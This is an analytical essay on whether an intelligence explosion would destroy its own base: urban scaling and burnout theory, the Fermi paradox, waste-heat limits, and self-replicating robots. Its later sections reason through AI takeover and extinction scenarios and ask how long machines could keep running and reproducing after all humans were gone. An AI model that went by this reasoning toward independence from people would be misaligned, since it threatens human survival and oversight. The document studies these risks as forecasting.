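A second theory of explosive growth comes from research on cities, and it treats collapse as a standing danger. In 2007, Luís Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and colleagues compared cities of different sizes and found that many of their properties follow a power law:

Y = Y₀N^β

Here N is a city's population, Y is something the city produces, and Y₀ is a constant. If β is 1, a city twice as big produces twice as much. The measured values for GDP, patents and wages are above 1, typically around 1.2. At 1.2, doubling the population multiplies output by 2.3, so each person produces about 15% more. Crime and disease rise in the same way. Electrical cable length, road area and the number of petrol stations have a β below 1, so bigger cities need less of them per person.

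They attributed the high values to social contact. People in bigger cities meet more people, so ideas and infections spread faster. People in bigger cities also walk faster.

They then turned the power law into an equation for growth, which Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, reproduce:

dN/dt = (Y₀/E)N^β − (R/E)N

R is the amount of resources needed to maintain one person, and E is the amount needed to add one. The first term is the growth the city's resources could support if none went to upkeep, and the second subtracts the upkeep. When β is below 1, upkeep eventually takes all the resources and growth stops, as an animal stops growing when all its food goes into maintaining its body. When β is above 1, a city that is already growing has more and more resources left over after upkeep, and N becomes infinite at a definite date.

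No city can get there, because it would need infinite supplies. The theory offers two ways out. Either the city runs short and shrinks, or an innovation changes the constants in the equation and starts a new curve with a later singularity. (Railways might count as such an innovation, since a city with railways can draw food and fuel from much further away.) But the new curve starts with a larger population, so it leads to the next crisis sooner. The time available is roughly proportional to

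1 / N^(β − 1)

where N is the population at the start of the cycle. With β at 1.2, a city that begins its first cycle with a million people and has 100 years to innovate would have 63 years by the time it began a cycle with ten million.

More energy alone does not help much. On the earlier hyperbola, where capability becomes infinite in year 10, raising a ceiling from 100 to 200 times the starting level would extend growth by only 18 days. Wong and Bartlett therefore treat a new energy source as a short delay and look for innovations that change the shape or pace of growth, such as gains in efficiency.

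### Asymptotic burnout

Wong and Bartlett, who study life on other planets, apply the theory to a whole civilisation. They reason that if social contact makes cities grow explosively, and people can now reach almost anyone online, the world may start to behave like one huge city. It would then need innovations at ever shorter intervals. Eventually, the next innovation would take too long to produce, and the civilisation would collapse or fall back to a weaker state. They call this asymptotic burnout.

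Suppose the first interval is 100 years, β is 1.2, and each cycle starts with twice the population of the one before. Each interval is then about 13% shorter than the last. If an innovation always takes 20 years, the civilisation innovates in time for twelve cycles, the twelfth with less than two years to spare, but is too late in the thirteenth. If the time needed to innovate also fell by at least 13% per cycle, the civilisation would always innovate in time.

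Better machines might bring the next crisis closer by raising demand for power and materials, but they would also help engineers find the next solution sooner. An intelligence explosion would burn out only if demand sped up more than problem-solving did. That seems possible, because software can improve in weeks while a power station takes years to build, but it doesn't follow from β being above 1.

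Wong and Bartlett consider it plausible that AI would also raise β. People have limited time and attention for each other, but artificial agents could exchange information with far fewer limits and might come to dominate the whole network. If β rose above 2, they say, the intervals would add up to a finite time, so even a civilisation that met every deadline would reach a date after which it could no longer do so. If β stays between 1 and 2, the intervals add up to an infinite time, and a civilisation could in theory keep going forever.

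The threshold of 2 depends on how the population grows from one cycle to the next. The table again uses a first interval of 100 years.

| β | Starting populations of the cycles | Length of tenth interval | All intervals together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 … million | 63 years | No limit |
| 2.2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 … million | 6 years | About 560 years |
| 1.2 | 1, 2, 4, 8 … million | 29 years | About 770 years |

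Wong and Bartlett's threshold of 2 for β holds if each cycle starts with a fixed number of extra people. If each starts with a fixed percentage more, the intervals add up to a finite time for any β above 1. Growing populations usually grow by percentages, so under Wong and Bartlett's own theory, today's cities would already face a final date even without AI.

It is also hard to see how contact could push β above 2. A group of N members contains about N²/2 pairs, so β is 2 if every member deals with every other and output is proportional to the number of contacts. A higher β would require something more, such as contacts becoming more valuable as the network grows. Artificial agents might achieve this by sharing what they learn, but nobody has measured this effect.

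Wong and Bartlett do not think burnout is inevitable. A civilisation might work out where it is heading and choose stability over growth, which they call a homeostatic awakening. It would need to understand the danger early enough to change how it lives before the crisis. They give some small precedents. Governments banned the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, cut the world's nuclear warheads from over 70,000 to under 14,000, and agreed in 1982 to stop commercial whaling. In each case people had decades to act, and they gave up one product or practice without giving up growth. Bhutan is closer to their idea, since its government aims to maximise "Gross National Happiness" instead of GDP, but they admit that it may be a special case and was in little danger of burnout.

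### Does the theory hold for cities, or for the world?

Wong and Bartlett list the assumptions behind burnout and say that no evidence yet shows the idea to be true. The first is that the exponents are real. In 2011, the statistician Cosma Shalizi reanalysed income and economic output in American cities and found that other curves fit the data about as well as a power law, including one that rises only with the logarithm of population. Much of the power law's close fit came from plotting city totals, which are bound to rise with population. Population explained rather little of the difference between cities in output per person.

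This is a serious problem for the growth equation, because a logarithmic curve need not produce a singularity. If output per person rises by a fixed amount each time the population grows tenfold, total output still rises faster than population. But each additional person raises output per person by less, and growth under the same equation would never become infinite at a definite date.

Results also depend on how researchers define a city's boundaries. In 2015, Elsa Arcaute and colleagues drew the boundaries of cities in England and Wales in thousands of different ways, using population density and commuting. Most of the properties they measured rose in proportion to population, which corresponds to an exponent of 1. For the rest, the exponent varied considerably with the boundaries. An exponent of 1 gives ordinary exponential growth, with no singularity and no need for innovations to come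 ever faster.

Another problem is that the exponent comes from comparing different cities, while the growth equation describes one city over time. Jules Depersin and Marc Barthelemy compared the two in 2018, using traffic delays in 101 American cities over 32 years. The pooled data followed a curve of the expected type, but individual cities did not move along it as they grew. A city's congestion depended on its history as well as its size. Similarly, London may produce more per person than Leeds, but that difference is not enough to predict what would happen if Leeds doubled in size.

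Treating the world as one city is even harder to justify. The world's population fell behind von Foerster's curve in the early 1990s, just as the web was beginning to connect people, and its growth rate has kept falling. If easier contact made a population grow faster, the spread of the internet should have sped up that growth. Wong and Bartlett could reasonably reply that energy use or the number of artificial agents is a better measure than the number of people, but someone would then have to measure the exponent again for those quantities. Wong and Bartlett call for such studies.

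### Does the silence of the universe count as evidence?

If civilisations routinely burn out, that might explain why astronomers have found no convincing sign of one elsewhere, even though the galaxy is old enough for a spacefaring civilisation to have spread across it many times over. This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox. Robin Hanson gave the name "Great Filter" to whatever prevents lifeless matter from turning into a civilisation that spreads through space. The filter may be in humanity's past, for example if life almost never begins, or it may be in our future.

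Naudé uses a simple formula to show what the silence implies. The expected number of visible civilisations is

N × p × q

where N is the number of habitable planets, p is the chance that one of them produces a civilisation, and q is the chance that a civilisation goes on to spread through space. Astronomers have estimated that there are about 2 × 10^19 rocky planets around Sun-like stars. If p is 10^-20, the expected number of civilisations is 0.2, and the sky would probably be silent even if every civilisation that arose went on to spread. The silence shows only that the product is small. In 2018, Sandberg, Ord and Eric Drexler argued that scientists know so little about the factors involved that nobody should be surprised if humanity is alone.

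Naudé thinks q may be the small factor, and that the Industrial Revolution may itself be the Great Filter. He compares economic growth since 1700 to a cancer that grows until it kills its host. His estimates of how long industrial civilisation has left vary more than thirtyfold, from under 400 years, based on thermodynamic limits, to as much as 13,000. If a superintelligent AI made the economy grow explosively, he expects that growth to reach a lethal limit about 26 years after the AI's invention. The cancer comparison is circular, because a cancer is by definition growth that the body fails to control. The human birth rate shows that industrial societies can control at least one kind of growth.

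In 2024, the astronomer Michael Garrett made a more direct link to AI. He proposed that civilisations develop superintelligent AI before they can settle other planets securely, that this usually ends them, and that a technological civilisation therefore lasts less than 200 years. Such short lives would explain the silence. If a new civilisation appeared somewhere in the galaxy every century and lasted 200 years, only two would exist at any time, and in a galaxy about 100,000 light years across they would be very unlikely to notice each other.

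A well-known objection is that an AI able to destroy its makers might outlive them. It would not need air or food, could survive long journeys, and would have the same reasons as anyone else to want more energy and materials. If AI often replaced its makers and then spread, astronomers ought to see machine civilisations instead of biological ones. The death of the makers therefore doesn't explain why astronomers have found no signs of other civilisations, unless the machines also die, stay small or hide.

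This objection gives the planetary-catastrophe argument only limited support, because in that argument the machines do die, along with the industry that kept them running. Suppose someone starts out thinking that three possibilities are equally likely: civilisations are extremely rare, they are common but wreck themselves together with their machines, or they are common and their machines spread visibly. A silent sky rules out the third and raises the probability of each of the first two from a third to a half, but it does not show which of them is true. If civilisations are rare, their absence is no evidence of what an intelligence explosion would do on Earth.

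Collapse would also have to be almost universal to explain a silent universe. If a thousand civilisations within view each had a 1% chance of avoiding it, the chance that all of them failed would be about 1 in 23,000. The planetary-catastrophe argument could be right about Earth even if many other civilisations escaped, so it could give us reason to worry about this planet without explaining the silence.

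Wong and Bartlett's solution is also weak evidence for collapse, because the sky would be silent whether civilisations burn out and disappear or choose stability, stop expanding and become hard to detect. Wong and Bartlett accept that the proportion of each makes no difference to what astronomers see. They do make one testable prediction, that a civilisation close to burnout should be unusually easy to spot because it would be releasing so much energy and altering its planet so quickly. Nobody has found one, although such a phase would be brief and today's telescopes could easily miss it.

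### What collapsed populations have in common

Better evidence of collapse comes from Earth. In 1944, the US Coast Guard released 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island, in the Bering Sea, as an emergency food supply. The island had no wolves and plenty of lichen, which reindeer eat in winter. In 1963, the biologist David Klein estimated that the herd had grown to 6,000. When he returned in 1966, he found 42. The reindeer had eaten most of the lichen, which takes decades to grow back, and a very harsh winter then killed nearly all the starving animals. The herd had overshot its food supply, and the winter determined when it collapsed.

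Other populations level off instead. Von Foerster and his students mention fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in laboratory dishes, whose numbers can follow S-shaped curves quite closely. There is no clear case of the collapse that the theory of cities predicts. Wong and Bartlett list Angkor, Babylon, Chichen Itza and Pompeii as great cities that were abandoned, for reasons ranging from volcanoes and invasion to deforestation and overpopulation. A volcano buried Pompeii, so its own growth did not end it. Cities abandoned because of deforestation or overpopulation would be better examples, but even these need not have involved the accelerating growth that the theory describes. Modern cities have been very hard to destroy permanently, and Hiroshima and Nagasaki are thriving today despite the atomic bombs.

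Sometimes growth changes a whole planet and ruins other forms of life without destroying the one that grew. More than two billion years ago, microbes that lived on sunlight filled the atmosphere with oxygen, which was poisonous to much of the life around them. Wong and Bartlett list this among the dangerous side effects of life's growing use of energy, but the microbes that caused it survived, and their descendants still produce oxygen. An intelligence explosion that made the Earth unpleasant for people but left the machines in working order would resemble this case more than that of the reindeer.

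The reindeer herd grew by about 32% a year on average, which is fast for large animals but far slower than a hyperbola near its singular date. The human population followed a hyperbola, then slowed down without a crash. So as far as this small collection of cases can show, explosive growth doesn't usually end in collapse, and a population can collapse without it. The reindeer died because their food grew back much more slowly than they bred, and hunger didn't cut their numbers until most of the lichen had gone. People, by contrast, began having smaller families while food production was still rising.

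## Could its energy use make the Earth uninhabitable?

The reindeer on St Matthew Island destroyed their own food supply. The nearest equivalent for machines may be the heat they produce. Almost all the energy people and machines use on Earth ends up as waste heat, whether it is used to light a room or train an AI.

### The planet's heat budget

The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, which averages 238 watts per square metre over the whole surface, day and night. It sends the same amount back to space as infrared radiation. If machines add heat, the planet warms until it radiates the extra as well. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so a small amount of warming gets rid of a lot of heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, turn this balance into a formula for the rise in surface temperature. With figures for the Earth, it is

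ΔT = 288 × [(1 + Q/238)^(1/4) − 1]

Here Q is the added heat in watts per square metre, and 288 kelvin (15 °C) is the Earth's average surface temperature.

People use about 2 × 10^13 watts, so Q is now about 0.04 watts per square metre. The greenhouse gases people have added to the air have an effect of about 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly seventy times as large. Waste heat still does little to warm the climate, except in dense cities.

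A hundred times present energy use would be 2 × 10^15 watts, or about 4 watts per square metre, which is close to the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. The formula gives a rise of 1.2 °C, but it leaves out feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice uncovers darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight. With such feedbacks included, climate scientists' best estimate for doubled carbon dioxide is about 3 °C. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, mentions speculation among climatologists that 2 × 10^15 watts might melt the polar ice caps. He takes 10^15 watts as a fairly liberal limit for the whole planet. Shared among ten billion people, that would be 100 kilowatts each, about forty times what the average person uses now.

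If energy use reached a thousand times its present level, or 2 × 10^16 watts, the Earth's radiating temperature would rise by about 10 °C. This is the temperature the planet appears to have from space, about 255 kelvin, because most of its radiation escapes from high in the atmosphere. The formula gives a rise of about 11 °C at the surface. Balbi and Lingam cite a 2010 estimate that 12 °C of warming could make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for people and most other mammals. They also cite a 2018 study in which a rapid rise of about 6 °C was enough to collapse global biodiversity, because species that depend on one another die out together.

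The oceans might also be at risk at about the same level. In a runaway greenhouse, evaporating water traps heat faster than the planet can shed it, until the oceans are gone. Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, report that in detailed climate models, sunlight must become between 10% and more than 21% stronger to start this process. If waste heat acts like extra sunlight, as they assume, 10% corresponds to 1.2 × 10^16 watts and 21% to 2.6 × 10^16 watts. The simple formula gives only 7 to 14 °C of warming for these amounts, so it seriously understates the danger at the upper end.

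### Centuries at the usual pace

Most work on waste heat concerns ordinary economic growth. In *Limits to economic growth* (2022), the physicist Tom Murphy notes that the world's energy use has grown by roughly 2.3% a year, or tenfold a century. If this continued, people would use 100 trillion watts in 2100 and 1,000 trillion in 2200. In just over 400 years, they would use more power than all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and the surface would be hot enough to boil water. About 900 years later, they would need the entire output of the Sun.

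Murphy thinks energy use will probably peak within decades, because fossil fuels made the growth possible and will run short, so he does not predict this outcome. His calculation shows that growth at a familiar, modest-looking rate can't last long on a single planet. Balbi and Lingam similarly conclude that, on any Earth-like world, a civilisation whose energy use grows by about 1% a year makes its planet uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years.

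The time available depends little on the exact heat threshold. It falls only from about 400 years to about 300 when Abbot and Malani replace Murphy's boiling point with the runaway greenhouse, which needs at most a tenth as much heat. The time available depends far more on the growth rate of energy use, to which it is inversely proportional. An intelligence explosion would affect the heat budget mainly by changing that rate.

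### How many doublings from today's data centres?

According to the International Energy Agency, the world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. That is an average of 55 gigawatts, or about 0.3% of all the energy people use, and much of it went to ordinary computing rather than AI. The table shows how long data centres alone would take to reach various levels of energy use. The third column assumes that their use keeps growing at the pace the agency projects up to 2030, roughly doubling every five years.

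| Data-centre power | Doublings from 2025 | At the projected pace | One doubling a year | One doubling a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^13 watts (everything people use now) | 8.5 | 45 years | 8.5 years | 8.5 months |
| 2 × 10^15 watts (like doubling carbon dioxide) | 15 | 80 years | 15 years | 15 months |
| 1.2 × 10^16 watts (lowest estimate for a runaway greenhouse) | 18 | 95 years | 18 years | 18 months |
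| 2.6 × 10^17 watts (surface water boils in Murphy's formula) | 22 | 115 years | 22 years | 22 months |

The table counts only electricity. A typical nuclear power station turns about a third of its heat into electricity and releases the rest, so data centres running on nuclear power would reach each level about one and a half doublings sooner.

Energy use would have to double fewer than three times to go from the level with an effect similar to doubled carbon dioxide to the level that could start a runaway greenhouse. At the projected pace, this would take about fourteen years, long enough for people to notice the warming and debate it. At one doubling a month, it would take less than three months.

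The oceans would delay some of the warming, because water heats slowly. If power doubled every month, the heat released on the way to 2 × 10^15 watts would total about 8 × 10^21 joules, enough to warm the top 100 metres of the ocean by only about 0.05 °C. Even at 2 × 10^16 watts, this layer would take about two and a half years to warm by 10 °C if none of the heat escaped. Air and land would warm sooner because they store much less heat, but fast growth could still take power use far past a safe level before the planet had fully responded.

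But the faster columns of the table require an extraordinary amount of construction. In the month before data centres reached 2 × 10^15 watts, builders would have to add 10^15 watts of new capacity, which is fifty times the world's current power use. No construction industry run by people could do that, even with advice from very intelligent computers.

### Robots that build robots

Producing this much heat would require an industrial explosion, in which robots build more robots and factories. That would probably begin after an intelligence explosion and proceed more slowly, because factories take time to build.

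Growth in output might go through three stages. First, AI would direct human workers. Expert instructions might make the average manual worker about twice as productive, and better-run firms could perhaps triple output. If people who had lost office jobs also moved into manual work, the number of manual workers might double. Together these changes would raise output roughly tenfold. Growth would then slow, because the number of people and the amount each can do are limited.

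In the second stage, robots would do all the physical work, including making more robots and factories. One way to estimate how fast they could do this is to calculate how long today's industrial equipment takes to produce its own value. In 2022, American manufacturers used about $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings to produce about $2.6 trillion of value. If they had produced only more equipment and buildings, they could have doubled their stock in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to one year. The estimate is rough because part of that value pays for labour, and factories also need materials and parts from elsewhere.

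Doubling times would probably shorten as production grew, because manufacturers usually find cheaper methods as they gain experience. Across the economy, costs have halved with about every three doublings of production. If robots followed that pattern and the first doubling took a year, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three eighteen months and the three after that nine months.

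The third stage would use very small machines, which can copy themselves faster than large ones. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days, which gives some idea of the possible speed, although animals, unlike these machines, don't need chip factories to reproduce.

An industrial explosion would need fewer doublings than data centres alone to reach a given level of energy use. If robots have taken over all of industry and the world's energy use then doubles whenever the stock of robots does, seven doublings would take it past 2 × 10^15 watts and ten would take it to about 2 × 10^16. At one doubling a year, it would reach these levels in seven and ten years. On the accelerating schedule, it would reach the first in about four years and nine months and the second seven or eight months later.

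The planet might be able to support that many machines. If robots used 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, they would have about 10^16 watts. If each needed 100 watts, roughly what a human body uses, that would power 10^14 robots, or about 12,000 for every person alive. Energy might limit their number before raw materials did, since capable machinery can, like the human body, consist mostly of common elements such as carbon, oxygen and hydrogen.

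Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect humanity to die out in something like this way. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that heat would limit a superintelligence that kept building power stations and computers, and that the rising temperature could kill people as a side effect. The machines' own growth might only level off at that limit.

### Machines that cook their own food supply

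The closest study of machines that overheat their surroundings is about microscopic robots that can copy themselves. In *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler warned that such robots might escape and turn all life on Earth into more robots, an outcome later called "grey goo". Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, calculated how fast this could happen. ("Ecophagy" means eating the environment.) Nobody has built such robots, but the calculation shows how heat limits a process that could otherwise double every few minutes.

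Freitas's first estimate ignored heat. A robot of about 70 million atoms might copy itself in around 100 seconds. With ideal access to food, one robot and its descendants could convert the biosphere into more robots in about two hours. Robots drifting on the wind from a single site would need about a month to cover the Earth, but whoever released them could shorten this by starting at many sites.

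He then added heat. Foreseeable methods would release about 100 million joules for each kilogram of new robot. Most of this would come at the end, because the final doubling makes as many robots as all the earlier ones together. For the planet to warm by only 4 °C, he found, the whole process would have to take about 20 months. This implies a final output of about 10^16 watts. (The heat budget above gives nearly 6 °C for that amount. Freitas assumed that the Earth absorbs all the sunlight that reaches it, so his extra heat was a smaller share of the total.)

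In one of his examples, the robots keep the Earth's average temperature at or below 300 kelvin, or 27 °C. They can double every 100 seconds until they have converted 0.001% of living matter. After that, the heat they release each second cannot rise, so their growth changes from exponential to linear. They add the same mass of new robots every day, and each doubling takes twice as long as the last. The remaining 17 doublings take about seven months.

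Robots that did not slow down might end their own growth. Freitas points out that the water in living things boils above 373 kelvin, which would deprive the robots of the chemistry they need to digest living things. Wood and other dry matter can catch fire at around 500 kelvin. This is one of the few cases in the literature where a runaway machine process ruins what it depends on through its own waste heat. The limit applies because the robots eat living things, so a data centre that runs on uranium would not lose its fuel if the forests burned.

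The amount of warming also depends heavily on where the heat goes. Burning the whole biosphere would release about 10^23 joules. If this heat spread evenly through the oceans and the upper crust, they would warm by about 0.01 °C. If it all stayed in the living matter and the robots eating it, Freitas calculates that they would warm by about 5,000 °C. Fast growth gives heat little time to spread, so closely packed machines may overheat long before the planet does.

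Freitas's limit depends on how much energy the robots waste as heat. If they released only a thousandth as much heat, which Drexler thought possible in theory, they could complete the final doubling in about 1,000 seconds without boiling the water around them. Freitas knew of no design that could do this. In a reply to Freitas, Peter McCluskey objected that robots could kill most living things without fully converting them, for example by turning 10% of what they ate into new robots and storing the rest for later. The destruction could then spread about ten times as fast as Freitas's limit suggests, with much the same result for people as complete conversion.

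### Can the machines avoid the heat?

A software-only explosion need not use more power at first, and all the world's data centres now add only about a ten-thousandth of a watt of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface. This is a good reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion would overheat the planet by itself. The danger would come from people or machines using more energy afterwards. They would have reasons to do so, because better software makes each computer more valuable and research may need more experiments as well as more thought. Murphy cites work in which greater use has cancelled out gains in efficiency. In UC San Diego's *The Outer Limits*, an article about his paper, he adds that even life in a virtual world would need physical resources to build and run the computers.

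Efficiency might keep power use down as output grows. Abbot and Malani start from a simple identity:

growth in power = growth in population + growth in income per person − growth in efficiency

Between 1965 and 2020, the first two terms on the right were about 1.5% and 1.7% a year, and efficiency improved by about 1.2%, so power use grew by about 2.1%. If the population stopped growing and efficiency kept improving at that rate, people could become 1.2% richer every year without using more power. In the fuller models, waste heat either stops economic growth within a few hundred years or never does, depending on which plausible assumptions are used. More people can even postpone the limit by having more ideas about how to save energy, and artificial researchers might do the same.

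Improving efficiency helps a lot when growth is slow, but an explosion leaves little time for it. Suppose the energy efficiency of computers doubles every two years. If the amount of computing doubles every year, power use doubles only every two years, and data centres take 30 years instead of 15 to reach 2 × 10^15 watts. If computing doubles every month, they take about 16 months instead of 15. AI could speed up improvements in efficiency too, but those improvements have a limit. On the rough guess used earlier, Landauer's limit leaves conventional computing about 17 more doublings of efficiency. Using all of them would let computing double about 32 times, instead of 15, before it produced that much heat. Other machines have much less room to improve. Murphy notes that electric motors are already 80 to 90% efficient and that LED lights are within a factor of three of the theoretical best.

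Solar power adds less heat than nuclear fission or fusion because most of the sunlight it uses would have warmed the Earth anyway. Panels add heat only by absorbing light that would otherwise have been reflected to space. The Earth reflects about 30% of sunlight, so in Balbi and Lingam's ideal case, where perfectly black panels turn all light into useful power, each watt of power adds 0.3 watts of heat.

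Real panels would help less. A panel that absorbs 100 watts and turns a fifth of it into electricity supplies 20 watts and adds at most 30 watts of heat, or 1.5 watts of heat for each watt of electricity. A nuclear power station adds about 3 watts of heat for each watt of electricity. Switching to solar power would therefore halve the heat and allow one more doubling, or two if panels became 40% efficient. The panels would add less heat on dark ground, which reflects little light anyway.

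The amount of land available would also limit solar power on the ground. To supply 2 × 10^15 watts of electricity, panels that convert a fifth of the sunlight would have to cover more than a third of the world's land. Farms and forests need the same light, so this could make the Earth a poor place for people even with little added heat. Mirrors in space could send more sunlight to the panels, but that would add heat to the planet, just as a reactor would.

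Another possibility is to block some sunlight. Blocking less than 2% of it would offset 2 × 10^15 watts of waste heat, and Balbi and Lingam mention doing this with reflective particles in the air or sunshades in space. But the shade would have to grow with the waste heat, and even blocking all sunlight would allow only about six more doublings from that level. Freitas rejected giant sunshades in 1999 because they would devastate photosynthesis. That objection is decisive for people and other animals that depend on plants, but it might not apply to machines with their own power supply.

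Moving industry off the planet avoids the limit, as Abbot and Malani acknowledge. Computing is unusually easy to move because its products weigh nothing. A data centre in orbit can send its answers to Earth by radio and radiate its heat into space, although any power it beamed down would end up as heat on the ground. To get rid of 2 × 10^15 watts, it would need about 2.2 million square kilometres of flat radiator panels, roughly the area of Saudi Arabia, assuming they were at 27 °C and radiated from both sides. The solar panels needed to generate the same power on the ground would cover a much larger area.

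Expansion into space might come too late, because growth there starts with almost nothing, while Earth already has factories, mines and power lines. Balbi and Lingam leave open whether a civilisation could expand into space before it ruined its own planet. They estimate that making another planet habitable would take up to 100,000 years with present abilities. Machines would not need breathable air, so they could leave much sooner than people.

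### Would the heat stop the machines too?

Warming that devastated living things would make little difference to many machines. A silicon chip can run at around 85 °C. If the air used to cool it warmed from 25 to 37 °C, the temperature difference between the chip and the air would fall from 60 to 48 degrees, and operators would need about a quarter more airflow to remove the same heat.

Power stations would also keep working. The highest possible efficiency of an engine that runs between a hot temperature, T_H, and a cold one, T_C, is

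1 − T_C/T_H

A power station using steam at 600 kelvin can convert at most 52% of the heat into work when the surroundings are at 288 kelvin, and 50% when they are 12 degrees warmer. Even if the surroundings reached the boiling point of water, the limit would be about 38%. But many stations would have to shut down at much lower temperatures than that, because they rely on rivers for cooling and were not designed for such heat. Machines with enough time and materials could build stations that were.

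The most heat-resistant machines might survive far higher temperatures. According to Freitas, diamond burns in air at 870 to 1,070 kelvin, and sapphire, another possible building material, softens at about 2,070 kelvin. But machines would lose precision at lower temperatures. Freitas cites Drexler's calculation that a microscopic force sensor would give a wrong reading 0.2% of the time at 300 kelvin, 3% at 500 and 16% at 1,000. Machines that had to place individual atoms might therefore stop working properly long before they melted.

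A complete runaway greenhouse would be too hot for today's electronics. Venus, which may once have gone through one, has a surface temperature of about 700 kelvin. But 2.6 × 10^16 watts of waste heat would take some 4,000 years to evaporate the Earth's oceans. Machines that doubled in number every year would have plenty of time to reduce their power use or leave the Earth.

Warming of roughly 12 °C would make much of the Earth uninhabitable for people, but well-designed machines could keep working at temperatures up to the boiling point of water. Heat in that range would end an intelligence explosion only if the machines still needed people to run the mines, chip factories and power stations.

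## Would an intelligence explosion destroy what it depends on, and would that stop it?

AI systems currently need people for almost everything, including generating their power, repairing their buildings and making their chips. An intelligence explosion that destroyed these arrangements would therefore cut off its own supplies.

### The argument in premises

No known author sets out the planetary-catastrophe argument step by step, so the following version is a reconstruction:

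1. A rapid intelligence explosion draws on a base of energy, chip factories, human workers and a biosphere that keeps the workers alive.
2. It moves too fast for people or machines to correct the harm it does.
3. It therefore damages that base severely.
4. Without the base, it cannot continue.
5. So it ends, and it ends in a catastrophe.

The closest published statement is AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*. (TAI stands for "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to remake society.) The essay argues that if everyone on Earth suddenly died, the power grid and the chip supply would fail too, so killing all humans would be "suicide for the TAI". This supports premise 4, but the essay is about a deliberate attack, whereas in the planetary-catastrophe argument the damage is a side effect of growth.

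Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and forecasts AI progress, comes closer to premise 3. She writes that machines growing without people would probably have to adapt to heating and pollution from their own industry. She treats this as one more problem for them to solve and does not predict that they would fail. *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, a competition essay, suggests that intense conflict among superintelligent machines could make the Earth uninhabitable for humans.

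Premises 2 and 4 are in tension. A faster explosion leaves less time to correct mistakes, but it also lets machines run their own mines and power stations sooner, after which losing people would do them little harm. A faster explosion is therefore not always more likely to stop itself, since the serious damage has to happen before the machines become independent.

### What the machines need from people

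Making an AI chip depends on companies in many countries. Mines at Spruce Pine in North Carolina supply much of the quartz for the crucibles in which manufacturers melt silicon. Companies, many of them Japanese, turn the silicon into wafers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on these wafers, and it buys the machines' mirrors from a German firm. Most leading AI chips come from factories in Taiwan, and most of their fast memory comes from South Korea. AI Impacts says that much of the necessary knowledge exists only in the minds of engineers, who pass it on through apprenticeship, and that other organisations have found it hard to copy.

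Damage to one part of a supply chain does not necessarily stop the rest. In September 2024, floods from Hurricane Helene closed the Spruce Pine mines, but chipmakers had enough stock to carry on. The mines were able to restart production within weeks because repair crews cleared the roads and restored power.

If the people disappeared, supplies would fail at different times. The chip lifetime in the table comes from AI Impacts, and the other entries are rough estimates.

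| What the machines use | How long it might last without people |
|---|---|
| Supply of new chips | Stops almost at once |
| Diesel for a data centre's backup generators | One to three days |
| Most of the power grid | Days to weeks |
| Solar panels | Decades, with falling output |
| AI chips already installed | 5–7 years |

Nobody has tested how long a grid would run unattended. In August 2003, a failed alarm program in Ohio left operators unaware that power lines were touching overgrown trees, and the resulting blackout reached about 50 million people. Some hydroelectric stations might run for months, but a nuclear reactor normally shuts down automatically when it loses its connection to the grid.

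An intelligence explosion could stop growing long before its machines stopped running, which helps the argument that it would limit itself. If its growth depended on ever more computers, closing the chip factories would be enough to end that growth.

A software-only explosion would be harder to stop this way. Suppose chips fail at random after six years on average, so half still work after about four years. If software kept doubling in efficiency every 4.5 months, as in the example from Chan and colleagues, the surviving half could do about 1,000 times as much work as the whole stock did at the start. This assumes the power stays on and losing computers does not slow research. Cotra expects that machines without people might begin by fitting more copies of themselves onto the same hardware, but would eventually run out of software improvements and have to build more hardware.

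A small remnant could last longer. If a data centre with its own solar panels had 100,000 chips and needed only 1,000 of them, random failures would take nearly 28 years to bring it below that number. The data centre would also need robots to replace parts and clean the panels, and those robots would wear out too. But machines with good enough robots could survive even if no chip factory was working when people disappeared, as long as they built one before the spare chips ran out.

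### How long will the dependence last?

Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. It would need chips, factories, power supplies and robots as well as intelligence. An AI that could run a power station does not count if people still run all the power stations.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about robots for years, disagree about when AI will stop needing humans. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty. His median estimate is fifty years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%.

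Much of the dispute is about robots. Six years ago, Lee visited a company whose robots were already delivering lunches around a university campus. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots, which seemed about to spread everywhere, still haven't. He suspects that reliability, repair costs and thin profits held them back. A humanoid robot whose elbow motor fails every week would be useless to most businesses, however well it moved in a demonstration. Cotra replies that humanoid robots are not very useful today mainly because their "brains" are poor, and that AI is improving those quickly.

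Their numbers differ less than their forecasts do. If factories make 10,000 humanoid robots this year, about the present scale, and double their output every year, they will have made about 10 million after ten years and more than 100 million after fourteen. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots. The main question is therefore whether today's robots are good enough for the doubling to have begun.

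They also disagree about unwritten knowledge. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra expects companies to train AI on much of this knowledge because it would be profitable, and future systems to work out the rest by trial and error. She also thinks AI might develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, instead of relying on robots. If that worked, AI could stop depending on people much sooner and with less warning.

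### Large-scale damage comes late

The version of the argument that relies on waste heat largely fails, because by the time the machines had built enough industry to overheat the Earth, they would need few or none of the people the heat would kill. Overheating the planet would take roughly a hundred to a thousand times today's energy use, and only robots that build more robots could construct that much industry quickly.

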